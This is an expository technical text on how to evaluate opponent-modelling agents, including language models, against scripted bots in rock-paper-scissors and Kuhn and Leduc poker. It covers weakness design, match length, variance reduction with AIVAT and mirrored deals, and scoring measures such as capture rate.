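
### Predicting bots that a network has not seen

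Lanctot and colleagues also tested how predictable the 43 bots are. For each bot, they trained a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence in order, to predict the bot's next move. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The networks predicted ROCKBOT perfectly, and their accuracy on the contest entries ranged from 48% to 94%.

In a second experiment, they trained a single network on games among 30 randomly chosen bots and tested it on the other 13, without telling it which bot was playing. They repeated this with ten different splits. The network predicted 69.1% of moves in games between training bots and 55.7% in games between held-out bots. When a training bot played a held-out bot, the network predicted 67.4% of the training bot's moves and 57.8% of the held-out bot's, so most of the drop came from predicting the moves of an unfamiliar bot, rather than from the training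 bots facing unfamiliar opponents.

The bots evidently have habits in common. Some of the accuracy is unsurprising, because the population includes several bots as simple as ROCKBOT, and an average over 13 bots does not separate these from the difficult ones. At 55.7% accuracy, a player who always beat the predicted move would earn about 0.34 points a round if the wrong predictions were spread evenly over the other two moves, though in practice the better bots would adapt.

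The result also shows a problem with testing agents on held-out bots. An agent trained on some bots in a population has an advantage against the others, even if it has never played them.

### Archetypes in poker

Poker players describe each other by how many hands they play (tight or loose) and by how often they raise instead of calling (aggressive or passive). A maniac raises with almost anything, a calling station calls with almost anything, and a rock plays few hands and rarely raises.

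Murgoci and colleagues wrote these styles as tables of probabilities for Leduc. Their maniac bets or raises 95% of the time with any cards. Their calling station always checks or calls. Their rock usually folds to a bet if it has a jack in the first round, or if it has neither a pair nor a king in the second. A best response wins 2.37 chips a hand from the maniac, 1.47 from the calling station and 0.52 from the rock. Equilibrium play wins 0.37, 0.64 and 0.22, so opponent modelling can add up to 2.00 chips a hand against the maniac, compared with 0.83 against the calling station and 0.30 against the rock.

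Archetype names are too vague to identify a bot, so evaluators need to publish its action probabilities as well. The maniac that Murgoci and colleagues wrote for Kuhn poker folds a jack to a bet and never bets with a queen. It bluffs and calls too often, but none of its actions lose money to an equilibrium player.

### Isolated blunders and small deviations

An archetype differs from equilibrium in many ways at once. Li and Huang wanted more control over the weakness, so they started from a computed equilibrium strategy for Leduc and changed it to make two suites of 12 bots.

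The bots in the first suite play the equilibrium strategy except at one or two decisions, where they always take the same wrong action. One such blunder is folding the best possible hand to a bet.

In Kuhn poker, a single mistake by the bot can be worth a lot to an agent and still be easy to miss. If the bot plays equilibrium in the second seat, except that it folds the king to a bet, an agent in the first seat can bet with every card and win 8/9 of a chip a hand on average. But an agent that started with the equilibrium strategy that never bluffs with the jack would never bet first, so it would never see the mistake and would keep losing 1/18 of a chip a hand on average. An agent using the equilibrium strategy that bluffs most often would bet into the bot's king about once in 18 hands.

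Even then, the agent would not see the king, because a folded card stays hidden. It would have to infer the blunder from how often the bot folds. If the agent bet with every card, the bot would fold 8/9 of the time, compared with 5/9 in equilibrium. A bot that never folded a king could fold at most 2/3 of the time, by folding every jack and queen, so after enough hands the agent could work out that the bot was folding kings.

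The bots in Li and Huang's second suite have no single blunder to find. They deviate from equilibrium at every decision through a shift in log-odds. For a choice between two actions, a shift of size $s$ changes the probability $p$ of one of them to $p'$:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + s .$$

If $s = \log 2$, the odds of the action double. A bot that should call 50% of the time calls 67% of the time, and one that should call 10% of the time calls 18%. A probability of zero stays at zero, so the bot gets its frequencies wrong but never takes an action that equilibrium play rules out. The equilibrium baseline therefore stays at the game value, or very close to it, since the computed equilibrium is approximate.

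Li and Huang used 12 bots, made from six styles of play, such as calling too often, at two strengths each. A best response wins between 0.20 and 1.84 chips a hand from these bots. Those are large sums in a game with a one-chip ante, but an agent needs a lot of evidence to win them. Li and Huang estimate that confirming a shift from 10% to 28% takes around 1,000 observations with their method. Even when they grouped similar decisions to collect evidence faster, 800 hands gave only 40 to 155 observations per group.

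The same agent got very different results on the two suites. In one comparison, Li and Huang fixed how strongly their agent leaned towards exploitation and had it play 800 hands against each bot. It won an average of 0.37 chips a hand more than the game value against the bots with isolated blunders, but only 0.017 more against the bots with small deviations, where it exploited 2 of the 12. An evaluator who used only one of these suites could badly misjudge the agent.

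### Choosing the size of a weakness

A simple way to control the size of a weakness is to mix a flawed strategy $b$ with an equilibrium strategy $y^*$. In each round the bot plays $b$ with probability $w$ and $y^*$ otherwise. Call the resulting strategy $y_w$. Then

$$\max_x u(x,y_w) \;\le\; (1-w)\,v + w \max_x u(x,b) .$$

This holds because no strategy earns more than the game value $v$ against $y^*$, or more than the ceiling against $b$. So if evaluators lower $w$ from 1 to 0.5, they can expect the possible gain over $v$ to fall by at least half. For example, the rock-paper-scissors opponent R226BOT amounts to a mixture of 40% constant scissors and 60% uniform play, and its ceiling is 40% of the ceiling against constant scissors.

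Testing an agent against the same weakness at several strengths shows how small a flaw it can exploit. Li and Huang wrote a "trusting" bot for Liar's Dice that challenges bids too rarely. A best response wins 0.20 chips a round more than the game value when the flaw is weaker and 0.40 more when it is stronger.

A mistake that looks serious may be worth very little to the agent exploiting it. In five-rank Leduc, Li and Huang tested a bot that calls with the best possible hand when it should raise, and a best response to it gained 0.046 chips a hand. Murgoci and colleagues had a Kuhn bot from which a best response could win only 0.001 chips a hand. They left it out when they calculated the share of possible winnings, because dividing by such a small number would mostly have magnified noise.

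Very large weaknesses are too easy to exploit. Almost any agent that tracks its opponent's moves will beat ROCKBOT, so matches against it can show whether an agent learns at all, but can't separate good modellers from mediocre ones.

### Making the weakness visible, but not too obvious

Evaluators should measure how often the weakness appears when the agent plays equilibrium or other reasonable strategies. For example, the Kuhn bot that folds kings would not show its weakness against an equilibrium strategy that never bets first. An evaluator could give the bot a related weakness in a more common situation, or accept that the test also measures whether the agent explores.

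A bot's weakness is also harder to identify if the cards stay hidden after a fold, because the agent has to infer both the bot's cards and its strategy. Evaluators can remove the need to infer the cards by revealing both hands after every round, as Game Arena did. They can also give the bot a weakness that does not depend on the cards, such as folding to every large bet.

Noise makes a rule harder to recognise. If a bot plays rock in 90% of rounds and chooses uniformly in the rest, the ceiling on the agent's average score falls from 1 point a round to 0.9. Noise may lower the agent's score further, because the agent has to keep a correct theory after an exception. *Rock paper scissors algorithms* describes programs that reset a predictor's score to zero as soon as it loses once. These programs react quickly when an opponent changes strategy, but an opponent that plays a random move every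 tenth round can confuse them. Evaluators should account for the noise when they compute the ceiling, or the agent will look worse than it is.

### Fresh seeds and unpublished bots

A computer's random moves usually come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Billings required fixed seeds so he could reproduce his tournament. One contestant, Tim Dierks, submitted a program that worked out the generator's state and won every round against the random player. Billings kept the program out of the contest and announced it as the winner of an unofficial class.

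A modern agent could do something similar if it can run code or remembers an earlier match in which the bot used the same seed. Using a new, secret seed for each match prevents the agent from replaying the bot's moves. The evaluator can still keep the match reproducible by recording the seed and publishing it afterwards.

Language models may also have read about published bots during training. The rules of Billings's seed bots have been on the internet for over two decades, along with code for some of them. A model might recognise ROTATEBOT after a few rounds and recall how to beat it. This still involves some opponent modelling, because the model uses the opponent's behaviour to choose its actions, but it doesn't show that the model could work out an unfamiliar opponent's strategy.

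Evaluators can publish how they generate bots but keep the specific bots private until the test is over. For example, they could draw a bot's frequencies at random, or randomly choose which decisions to alter in an equilibrium strategy. Renaming a familiar bot is not enough, because Billings's contestants never saw the names and a model can recognise the rule from the moves. A bot that uses a common rule also remains partly familiar when its parameters are new.

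### Human error and partly trained opponents

Most of these scripts resemble people only loosely. In the discussion of Billings's contest, Perry Friedman pointed out that people are bad at playing randomly. Most won't play rock ten times in a row, because it doesn't look random to them. SWITCHALOT imitates this habit crudely by repeating its last move only 12% of the time. But it keeps the same rate however much it loses, whereas a person may notice that an opponent has caught on and try something else.

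Murgoci and colleagues state that their flawed opponents do not adapt to the agent, which is the usual assumption. This keeps the best response well defined and easy to compute, but it also makes success against such bots weak evidence of how well an agent would play against people. One bot in the OpenSpiel population, ACTR_LAG2_DECAY, is meant to play more like a person by using ACT-R, a psychological model of human memory and thought. In poker, Li and Huang argue that small deviations across many decisions arise naturally in human play, which would make their second suite more realistic than the one with isolated blunders, but their bots still keep the same deviations throughout a match.

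An opponent's mistakes can also come from incomplete training. Li and Huang trained Liar's Dice opponents with a version of CFR that samples parts of the game tree, and stopped them after 32, 128, 512 or 2,048 iterations. They trained three opponents separately at each length, twelve in all, and the longest-trained were close to equilibrium. They fixed the training lengths and seeds beforehand, so they could not pick opponents that suited their method.

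Because the programs stop learning before the test, an evaluator can still compute exact best responses to them. The evaluator also doesn't have to invent their errors. But nobody has described those errors in advance, so it is harder to check from an agent's moves what it has learned. Exploiting them may also gain an agent little. Li and Huang's agent won more than the equilibrium strategy against 11 of the 12 programs, but by only 0.0065 chips a round on average. Errors left over from unfinished training also may not be the ones people make.

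## Setting up the matches: length, luck, memory and instructions

A match has to be long enough for the agent to find the bot's weakness and then exploit it. About 30 rounds are enough to tell the bot that plays scissors 60% of the time from a uniform player. In 30 rounds, the bot plays scissors 18 times on average and a uniform player 10 times. The standard error of the uniform player's count is $\sqrt{30 \times \tfrac13 \times \tfrac23} \approx 2.6$, so 18 is about three standard errors above its average.

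More generally, suppose an equilibrium player chooses an action with probability $p_0$ and the bot chooses it with probability $p$. The bot's expected count lies $z$ standard errors from the equilibrium player's after

$$n = \frac{z^2\, p_0 (1-p_0)}{(p-p_0)^2}$$

observations. Because the difference is squared, small weaknesses take far longer to detect. For three standard errors, a bot that plays scissors 60% of the time takes 28 rounds, but one that plays it 40% of the time takes 450.

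In this game, an agent can benefit from exploiting a bias before it is sure the bias exists. After ten rounds, scissors is the 60% bot's most common move in about 86% of matches, so an agent that switched to rock on that evidence would usually be right. Against a uniform opponent, the switch would not lower the agent's expected score.

Match length also affects the score. An agent that plays uniformly at random for 30 rounds and then always plays rock captures 70% of the available gain in a 100-round match and 97% in a 1,000-round match. A short match mainly tests how fast the agent learns, and a long one tests what it has learned by the end, so capture rates from matches of different lengths are not comparable.

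### Why poker takes more hands

By the formula above, a shift in a poker frequency from 0.10 to 0.28 should take only 25 observations to detect. Li and Huang's agent needs about 1,000 because it uses a much stricter test. It monitors 30 frequencies throughout the match, keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, and ignores deviations smaller than 0.10. It therefore acts on an observed frequency of 0.28 only if the whole confidence interval lies above 0.20, which requires a margin of error under 0.08. With Li and Huang's published constants, this takes about 860 observations, far more than an 800-hand match supplied for any category of decision.

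This explains why the agent acted on only 1 of the 12 Leduc bots with small deviations after 800 hands, but on 7 after 5,000. Those counts come from a version of the test that is slower at first and faster later. With the version in Li and Huang's main comparison, the agent acted on 2 of the 12 after 800 hands.

In the 5,000-hand matches, the agent lost about 0.002 chips a hand overall against two of the bots whose deviations it tried to exploit. In five-rank Leduc, a best response would have won an average of 0.38 chips a hand more than the game value. The agent's average gain over the whole match was zero after 800 hands, 0.002 after 2,400 and 0.007 after 5,000.

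The figure of 1,000 observations is not a minimum for every agent, because an agent with a looser test would act sooner, though it would also make more mistakes. But evaluators need to count observations of the relevant decision, not hands. If a decision comes up once in ten hands, even 25 observations take 250 hands.

### Folded cards and the cost of looking

Poker also hides some of the evidence. Suppose the agent holds the queen in Kuhn poker and checks, the bot bets, and the agent folds. The bot had either the jack or the king, and the agent never learns which. Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, deal with this by adding up the possibilities. Let $\beta(b_i \mid D)$ be the probability that an opponent with strategy $\beta$ takes action $b_i$ when holding cards $D$. The probability of the observed hand is then proportional to

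$$\prod_i \beta(b_i \mid D) \;\text{ after a showdown}, \qquad \sum_{D'} \prod_i \beta(b_i \mid D') \;\text{ after a fold},$$

where $D'$ runs over all the cards that the opponent could have held.

In the Kuhn example, the agent learns only about the sum of two probabilities, that the opponent bets with the jack and that it bets with the king. An equilibrium player bets with the jack a third of the time and always bets with the king, for a sum of 4/3. So does a bot that always bets with the jack and bets with the king a third of the time. The agent therefore can't distinguish the two using only hands in which it folds the queen. But calling with the queen earns −1 on average against the equilibrium player, the same as folding, and +1 against the other bot.

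The agent can call to see the bot's card, but it may lose chips by doing so. If the bot bets only with the king, each call with the queen loses 2 chips, while folding loses 1. Calling to learn how the bot plays is worthwhile only if enough hands remain for the agent to use what it learns.

Li and Huang also tested a simpler agent that tries out a suspected weakness in one hand in ten and exploits it fully only after its winnings from those trials confirm it. Against 3 of 24 Leduc bots, the winnings never confirmed a weakness, and the agent kept losing chips on trials and finished below the game value by as much as 0.068 chips a hand.

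### What an agent can learn in a few hundred hands

*Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* (Hoehn, Southey and colleagues, 2005) studies short matches of Kuhn poker because games against people last at most a few hundred hands. It tests two approaches to opponent modelling. In parameter estimation, the agent estimates the opponent's action probabilities and works out a reply. Expert algorithms instead choose among ready-made strategies according to how well each has done.

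Even in this tiny game, Hoehn and colleagues found it impractical to reach the most profitable strategy in a small number of hands, but their agents could soon do better than equilibrium play.

They also found that some equilibrium strategies speed up learning because they explore the opponent's play better. In Kuhn poker, the equilibrium strategy that never bluffs with the jack gives the first player no chance to see how the second responds to a bet. The one that bluffs most often gives about 44 chances in a 200-hand match with alternating seats, because it bets in 4/9 of the 100 hands where the player acts first. Both strategies earn the same on average against an equilibrium opponent, so gathering the extra information doesn't reduce expected winnings if there turns out to be nothing to exploit.

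Southey and colleagues used 200-hand matches in Leduc and averaged the results over 1,000 matches for each pair of players. Their agent started each match with 1,000 candidate opponent strategies drawn at random. After each hand, it updated the probability of each candidate with the formulas above. They compared three ways to choose a reply:

- a best response to all the candidates, weighted by probability;
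- a best response to the most probable candidate;
- a best response to one candidate drawn at random according to the probabilities.

Against a new random opponent in each match, the two methods that reply to a single candidate reached a steady winning rate within ten hands. The method that replies to the weighted set took longer, but total winnings differed little among the three. All three did clearly better than Vexbot, an earlier program that models opponents by counting how often they take each action.

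The agent learned this quickly partly because the opponents came from the same distribution as its candidates, which Southey and colleagues call the best possible scenario for it. Having so few candidates also made it look more certain than it should have been. In matches against an equilibrium opponent, one candidate dominated the other 999 in fewer than 20 hands. But a Leduc strategy covers 144 information sets, far too many to pin down in 20 hands, so the agent had found only the best match among its candidates.

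Because Vexbot had no prior expectations about its opponent, it could come to predict that the opponent always had a winning hand. It would then start folding, and once it folded, it no longer saw the cards that would have corrected the mistake.

The advantage was much smaller in Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, where Southey and colleagues ran 280 matches of 200 hands. The candidates came from an expert's model with ten parameters, such as how often a player bluffs relative to equilibrium play. The Bayesian agent and Vexbot won about the same amount, with the Bayesian agent slightly ahead late in the match. Southey and colleagues suggest that 200 hands may be too few to identify a good model in such a large game.

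These results suggest that good expectations about opponents can replace many observations. A language model trained on text about poker may therefore identify a calling station quickly but take much longer to find a weakness that poker books do not describe.

### Exact scores and mirrored deals

Luck can hide even a large difference in skill. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Claudico, a poker program that played 80,000 hands against four professionals. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, a huge margin by professional standards, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

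Evaluators can avoid this problem if they can read the agent's probability for every action at every information set. They can then calculate its expected earnings against the bot exactly, as they do for the equilibrium baseline. Li and Huang did this for every hand, so luck affected what their agent observed but not its score.

Language models make this harder. Kingston and colleagues read the probabilities that their open-weight models gave to each legal action. In Kuhn poker, covering both seats takes only 12 queries. But an agent with memory may change its strategy after every hand, so the evaluator would have to repeat the queries each time. If a model reasons before it answers, its action also depends on the reasoning it happens to write, so the evaluator would need many sampled answers for each decision.

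The evaluator always knows the bot's probabilities, so it can remove some of the luck by scoring each of the agent's moves at its expected payoff instead of its actual result. Against the 60% scissors bot, each rock scores 0.4, each scissors 0 and each paper −0.4. An agent that always plays rock then scores exactly 40 points in 100 rounds, without the usual standard deviation of 8.

Mirrored deals reduce luck without using anyone's probabilities. The evaluator runs a match, then runs it again with the seats and cards swapped, so the agent gets the cards the bot had before. Good cards then help each side equally.

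Against the Kuhn bot that always bets or calls, a best response wins 1/3 of a chip a hand. For an agent that plays this best response, the average of two unrelated hands has a standard deviation of 1.20 chips, compared with 0.24 for a mirrored pair. The evaluator therefore needs 26 times fewer hands for the same precision. The reduction is unusually large here because neither player acts at random.

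The agent must not remember the first match when it plays the second, or it could recognise the cards. Evaluators can use a fresh copy of the agent for the second match, but the two copies see different hands and may learn different things about the bot, so some of the luck remains.

### AIVAT step by step

AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool) uses the known probabilities of the deal and of at least one player's actions. The same Kuhn bot and best-responding agent show how it works when the evaluator knows only the bot's strategy.

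AIVAT first averages over the cards the bot could have held. Suppose the agent calls with the queen and beats the bot's jack, winning 2 chips. The bot would have bet the same way with the king, and the agent would have called and lost 2, so AIVAT records the average, 0. If the bot were more likely to bet with one card than the other, that card would get more weight in the average.

The next step corrects for the agent's own card. The evaluator needs an estimate $u$ of what the agent will earn with each card, and adds

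$$\sum_a \sigma(a)\, u(a) \;-\; u(a_{\text{dealt}}),$$

where $\sigma(a)$ is the probability of being dealt card $a$. With a best response, the agent earns −1 with the jack, 0 with the queen and 2 with the king, for an average of 1/3. If these are the estimates, the correction is 4/3 for a jack, 1/3 for a queen and −5/3 for a king. The corrected score is then 1/3 in every hand, and the luck has gone.

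Mistakes still lower the score by the full number of chips they lose. If the agent calls with the jack instead of folding, it loses 2 chips rather than 1. Adding the correction of 4/3 gives a score of −2/3, which is 1 chip less than the score for folding.

AIVAT similarly corrects for each public card and for each random action by a player whose strategy the evaluator knows. For example, if the bot happens to fold when it usually calls, AIVAT removes the estimated effect of that choice.

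Burch and colleagues prove that AIVAT is unbiased even if its estimates are poor, because each correction averages zero. Poor estimates only leave more luck in the score. The corrections also average zero in each hand whatever the agent learned from earlier hands, so evaluators can use AIVAT with an agent that adapts.

The table shows the standard deviation per hand, in chips, in their experiments. The last column shows the reduction in hands needed for the same precision.

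| Match | Strategy known to the evaluator | Chips won | AIVAT | Fewer hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, equilibrium player against a bot that calls or raises at random | The random bot's | 5.76 | 2.98 | 3.7 times |
| Same | The equilibrium player's | 5.76 | 1.44 | 16 times |
| Same | Both | 5.76 | 1.78 | 10 times |
| No-limit hold'em, a program against itself | One player's | 25.96 | 8.10 | 10 times |

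The first row is closest to a test with scripted opponents, because the evaluator knows the bot's strategy but not the agent's. The saving in that row is modest, partly because Burch and colleagues took their estimates from games between equilibrium players, and those estimates fit a random bot badly. An evaluator who wrote the bot can compute better estimates from its script, and *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that better estimates reduce the variance further.

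In the no-limit game, luck alone would give a standard error of about 18 big blinds per 100 hands after 5,000 hands. AIVAT cuts it to about 6. Without AIVAT, GPT-5.3's loss of 16 big blinds in the GTO Wizard Benchmark would have been hard to distinguish from breaking even.

Evaluators must settle the estimates before they see the results, because estimates fitted to the results can produce false scores. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) fitted the estimates to 10,000 hands played by Pluribus, a six-player poker program, and its human opponents, so that the scores varied as little as possible. Every player then appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. By choosing other estimates, they could make the same player appear to have won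 or lost.

Kim and Sandholm also reduced the number of hands still needed by up to 43% by giving less weight to hands with uncertain estimates. This weighting may bias the score, so it is risky when the evaluator wants to compare the score with an exact ceiling.

### How many matches to run

AIVAT cannot remove differences in what the agent learns. If an agent settles on a wrong theory early, it may play badly for the rest of the match. The rounds within a match are therefore not independent, so evaluators need several matches against each bot to estimate the agent's average score.

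Playing many hands gets expensive with some language models. Provost and colleagues paid $1,915 for GPT-5.4 to play 5,000 hands with extra high reasoning, or about 38 cents a hand. GPT-5.4 Nano's 5,000 hands cost only $3.27. Li and Huang's main comparison used 24 bots, with ten matches of 800 hands against each. At GPT-5.4's price per hand, that test would cost about $74,000.

Time is also a problem. GPT-5.4 took 636 hours in total, or nearly 8 minutes a hand. Hands can run in parallel if no memory carries over between them, but a model with memory has to play them in order. At that pace, a single 800-hand match would take more than four days. Smaller games need less reasoning and shorter prompts, which is another reason to use them.

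### What the agent remembers

A language model normally has access only to what is in its prompt, so the evaluator decides how much of the match history to include. If the prompt leaves out earlier rounds, as in the GTO Wizard Benchmark, the score only shows how well the model's usual style happens to do against the bot. That score is useful for comparison, as is the score from a match with a masked history.

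If the agent is given a summary of past rounds, what the test measures depends on who writes the summary. If the evaluator's program reports that the bot has played scissors 19 times in 30 rounds, the program has already done the counting, and the agent only has to choose rock. A summary that gives only counts would also make ROTATEBOT, which plays rock, paper and scissors in turn, look like a bot that chooses uniformly at random, because the counts leave out the order of moves. If the agent writes its own notes, the test also measures whether it notices what is worth recording.

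A full transcript leaves all of this work to the agent and makes the prompts long. If each round adds 10 tokens (the word fragments that language models read) and the agent rereads the whole history every round, it reads about 5 million tokens over a 1,000-round match. A low score may then mean that the agent lost track of a long text. If the agent can run code, it can count moves reliably, but the test then also measures whether it thinks to write the program.

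Kingston and colleagues tested three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters at three levels of memory: no memory, a one-line running summary, and the summary plus a transcript of recent hands. One measure was the share of decisions where a model always chose the same action from the same options. Memory lowered this share in 9 of the 13 combinations of model and game where the researchers could test for a decrease.

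The transcript sometimes had a much larger effect than the summary. Mistral-Nemo's share of constant play in Leduc stayed at 100% with the summary but fell to 17% with the transcript. More varied play is not necessarily better, though. Kingston and colleagues also checked whether the models moved closer to a best response during the match, and found no clear answer in any of 30 cases. They did not run a control with equally long prompts that contained no history, so the extra text alone may have changed the models' choices.

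### Sampling temperature and wording

Temperature controls how random a language model's word choices are. At zero, the model always gives its most likely reply. This does no harm when the best response is to play rock every round, but it makes a mixed strategy harder to play while the model is still learning. A higher temperature allows more variety, but can also make the model choose a worse action by chance after it has found the right one.

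In Kingston and colleagues' tests without memory, a model's action never changed with the situation in 16 of 46 combinations of model, game and opponent at temperature zero, but in only 5 at temperature 0.2. The effect of memory also looked weaker at 0.2, where memory clearly made play less constant in 4 combinations of model and game, down from 9. The results at temperature zero would have been misleading as general descriptions of the models, so evaluators should repeat a test at a second temperature.

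Temperature also affects what repeated matches can show. Kingston and colleagues set it to zero, so only the deal varied between their matches. Ten matches could therefore show how much the score depended on the cards, but not how much the model's choices might vary.

Small changes to the prompt can matter as much. With an earlier version of the prompts, Mistral-Nemo ignored its situation completely in Kuhn poker, while OLMo-2 did so in at most 37% of decisions, depending on the opponent. With the later version, OLMo-2 ignored its situation more often than Mistral-Nemo. A difference between models under one prompt may therefore reflect the prompt more than the models.

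### What the agent is told about its opponent

The instructions determine how much the agent has to discover and whether it has any reason to look.

| What the agent is told | What it still has to work out | How the result could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the opponent | Whether there is a weakness, what it is, and whether the opponent will adapt | An agent may notice the weakness but play safe |
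| The opponent follows a fixed rule | What the rule is and how to exploit it | The agent may be more cautious when nobody promises that the rule is fixed |
| The opponent is weak | What the weakness is | The agent may guess a common weakness without learning from the match |
| The opponent plays an equilibrium | Whether the description is true | An agent that believes it has no reason to look for a weakness |

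COPYBOT follows a fixed rule, but its moves depend on the agent's move in the previous round. An agent told that the opponent "never changes its strategy" might wrongly conclude that its own moves don't affect the opponent's.

Kingston and colleagues told their models to assume an unexploitable opponent when asking what the opponent might hold, but said nothing about the opponent when asking for an action. They did not vary this wording, so the size of its effect is unknown. Evaluators could measure it by running the same bot under each description in the table.

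The agent should also know how long the match will last and what counts as success. Paying a chip to see the bot's card makes sense with 500 hands left, but not with two. If the goal is to earn as many chips as possible, the agent should keep exploiting the bot to the end. If the goal is only to finish ahead, an agent with a large lead can stop taking risks, and its capture rate will fall even if it models the bot perfectly.

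## Scoring how much of the available gain an agent captures

After a match, the evaluator knows what the agent earned and what an equilibrium strategy and a best response would each have earned against the same bot. Researchers combine these numbers into a score in several ways, and the same agent can count as having exploited the bot under one score but not under another.

### One Kuhn match scored six ways

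Suppose an agent plays 360 hands of Kuhn poker against the bot that always bets or calls. The agent has learned to take every queen to a showdown, and it plays its kings correctly. But it also bets or calls with 70% of its jacks, which cannot win a showdown. On average it wins 2 chips with a king, breaks even with a queen and loses 1.7 chips with a jack, so it earns 0.1 chips a hand, or 36 chips in the match. An equilibrium strategy would earn 40 chips and a best response 120.

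Let $\bar u$ be the agent's average earnings per hand over $T$ hands, $v$ the game value (zero when the players alternate seats), $B$ the equilibrium baseline and $C$ the ceiling. The table uses expected earnings, which exclude luck, and the equilibrium strategy that never bluffs with the jack.

| Measure | Formula | This agent | Equilibrium strategy | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total winnings, in chips | $T\bar u$ | 36 | 40 | 120 |
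| Win rate, as share of hands won | hands won / $T$ | 50% | 39% | 50% |
| Gain over the game value | $\bar u - v$ | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| Regret to the best response | $C - \bar u$ | 0.233 | 0.222 | 0 |
| Share of the ceiling | $(\bar u - v)/(C - v)$ | 30% | 33% | 100% |
| Capture rate | $(\bar u - B)/(C - B)$ | −5% | 0% | 100% |

The share of hands won is the least useful of these. The agent wins as many hands as a best response does, and so would a player who copied the bot and broke even. They differ in how much they lose with the jack. Poker players usually avoid this problem by using "win rate" to mean average winnings, such as big blinds per 100 hands.

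The agent did slightly worse than the equilibrium baseline, a strategy that plays the same way against every opponent. It seems to have exploited the bot only when its winnings are measured from the game value, since it made a profit and won 30% of the ceiling.

An agent with a negative capture rate may still have learned something. This agent captured the entire available gain of 0.222 chips a hand over the equilibrium strategy by calling with every queen, but it lost 0.233 chips a hand through its mistakes with the jack. Evaluators can see both effects by breaking the score down by card or by decision.

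Against a single bot, gain, regret, share of the ceiling and capture rate all rank agents in the same order. If equilibrium play wins a share $s_0$ of the ceiling and the agent wins a share $s$, then

$$\text{capture rate} = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}.$$

Here $s_0$ is one third, so an agent that wins half the ceiling has captured only 25% of the available gain. Regret is related to the capture rate by

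$$C - \bar u = (1 - \text{capture rate})\,(C - B).$$

The choice of measure affects how well an agent appears to do against one bot, and can change the ranking of agents when evaluators average over several bots.

### What published scores subtract

| Source | Score | Subtracted from earnings | Divided by the ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murgoci and colleagues | Share of the ceiling | Nothing | Yes |
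| Li and Huang | Gain per hand | Game value | No |
| Kingston and colleagues | Change in earnings during the match | Earnings in the other half of the match | No |
| Lanctot and colleagues | Points per 1,000 rounds | Nothing | No |

In rock-paper-scissors, equilibrium play earns zero against every bot, so subtracting that baseline would not change Lanctot and colleagues' scores. Subtracting it would change scores in poker. Murgoci and colleagues describe a share of zero as "baseline play", but an equilibrium strategy usually scores more than that. One of their Kuhn bots always bets or calls with the queen, never bets with the king and calls with it only 60% of the time. Against this bot, equilibrium play wins 0.166 chips a hand and a best response wins 0.217, so a player who never adapts can get 76% of the best-response score.

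Murgoci and colleagues include a table of what equilibrium play earns against each bot, and they mark its average on their graphs of chips won, so readers can subtract it from an agent's winnings. But the table doesn't match the equilibrium strategy they say they used, which bluffs with a third of its jacks. In the first seat, that strategy would win 0.222 chips a hand from the bot that always checks or folds. The table gives 0.067, which fits a strategy that bluffs with a tenth of its jacks. Using this lower figure as the baseline makes capture rates against this bot look higher than they would with the stated strategy.

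Against the 24 Leduc bots that Li and Huang wrote, their main agent was earning 0.209 chips a hand above the game value by the end of the match, while a best response earned 1.169 above it. The agent therefore captured 18% of the available gain. If equilibrium play earned an average of 0.05 above the game value against these bots, the capture rate measured from that baseline would be 14%.

### Averaging over bots

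There are two natural ways to combine capture rates from $K$ bots. The evaluator can average them, or can add up the gains first and divide once:

$$\frac1K \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\bar u_k - B_k}{C_k - B_k} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\sum_k (\bar u_k - B_k)}{\sum_k (C_k - B_k)} .$$

The left-hand formula gives every bot equal weight. The right-hand one, the pooled capture rate, weights each bot by how much there was to gain from it. The two can give very different results. In Kuhn poker, for example, opponent modelling can add 0.856 chips a hand against the bot that always checks or folds, but only 0.051 against the bot that always bets its queens. An agent that captures all of the first gain and none of the second has an average capture rate of 50% and a pooled rate of 94%. An agent that does the reverse has the same average but a pooled rate of 6%.

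Plain averages of chips won have the same bias towards the most exploitable bots. Li and Huang compared their main agent with the simpler one that tests a suspected weakness in one hand in ten. The simpler agent had the higher average gain after 5,000 hands against each of the 12 Leduc bots with small deviations. This was because of one bot, from which it won 0.65 chips a hand while the main agent won 0.20.

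Counting the bots that an agent beats has the opposite fault, because it ignores the size of the gains. In Li and Huang's 800-hand comparison, the main agent won significantly more than the game value against 13 of 24 bots, and the simpler agent did so against 11. The two agents look similar by that count, but the main agent's average gain was six times as large.

### Flat in chips, rising as a share

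AlphaExploitem, Murgoci and colleagues' poker program, seemed to make no progress in chips against seven held-out Kuhn bots, even though its share of the ceiling rose. The choice of average explains this difference. The last column below shows how much an extra 0.03 chips a hand would add to its share of the ceiling for each bot.

| Held-out Kuhn bot | Equilibrium baseline | Ceiling | Added share from 0.03 chips |
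|---|---|---|---|
| P1Passes | 0.078 | 0.439 | 7 points |
| Switch (alternates between two styles) | 0.072 | 0.333 | 9 points |
| DefBluff | 0.023 | 0.275 | 11 points |
| Trap | 0.049 | 0.191 | 16 points |
| PosAggr | 0.038 | 0.117 | 26 points |
| Pro | 0.009 | 0.066 | 45 points |
| Pro2 (almost equilibrium) | 0.000 | 0.001 | 3,000 points |

An improvement of 0.03 chips against any one of these bots raises the average winnings by only 0.004 chips, which would be hard to see on a graph. If the improvement comes against Pro, the average share of the ceiling rises by nearly 8 percentage points, even after leaving out Pro2, as Murgoci and colleagues did. If it comes against P1Passes, the average share rises by about 1 percentage point.

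Murgoci and colleagues give this explanation too, but then write that the chip average hides improvements against "the most exploitable" bots, when the arithmetic implies that it hides improvements against the least exploitable ones. The program's average share could also have risen without the program winning more overall. If its winnings rose by 0.03 chips a hand against each of Trap, PosAggr and Pro and fell by 0.03 against each of the top three bots in the table, its average winnings would stay the same and its average share would rise by 10 points.

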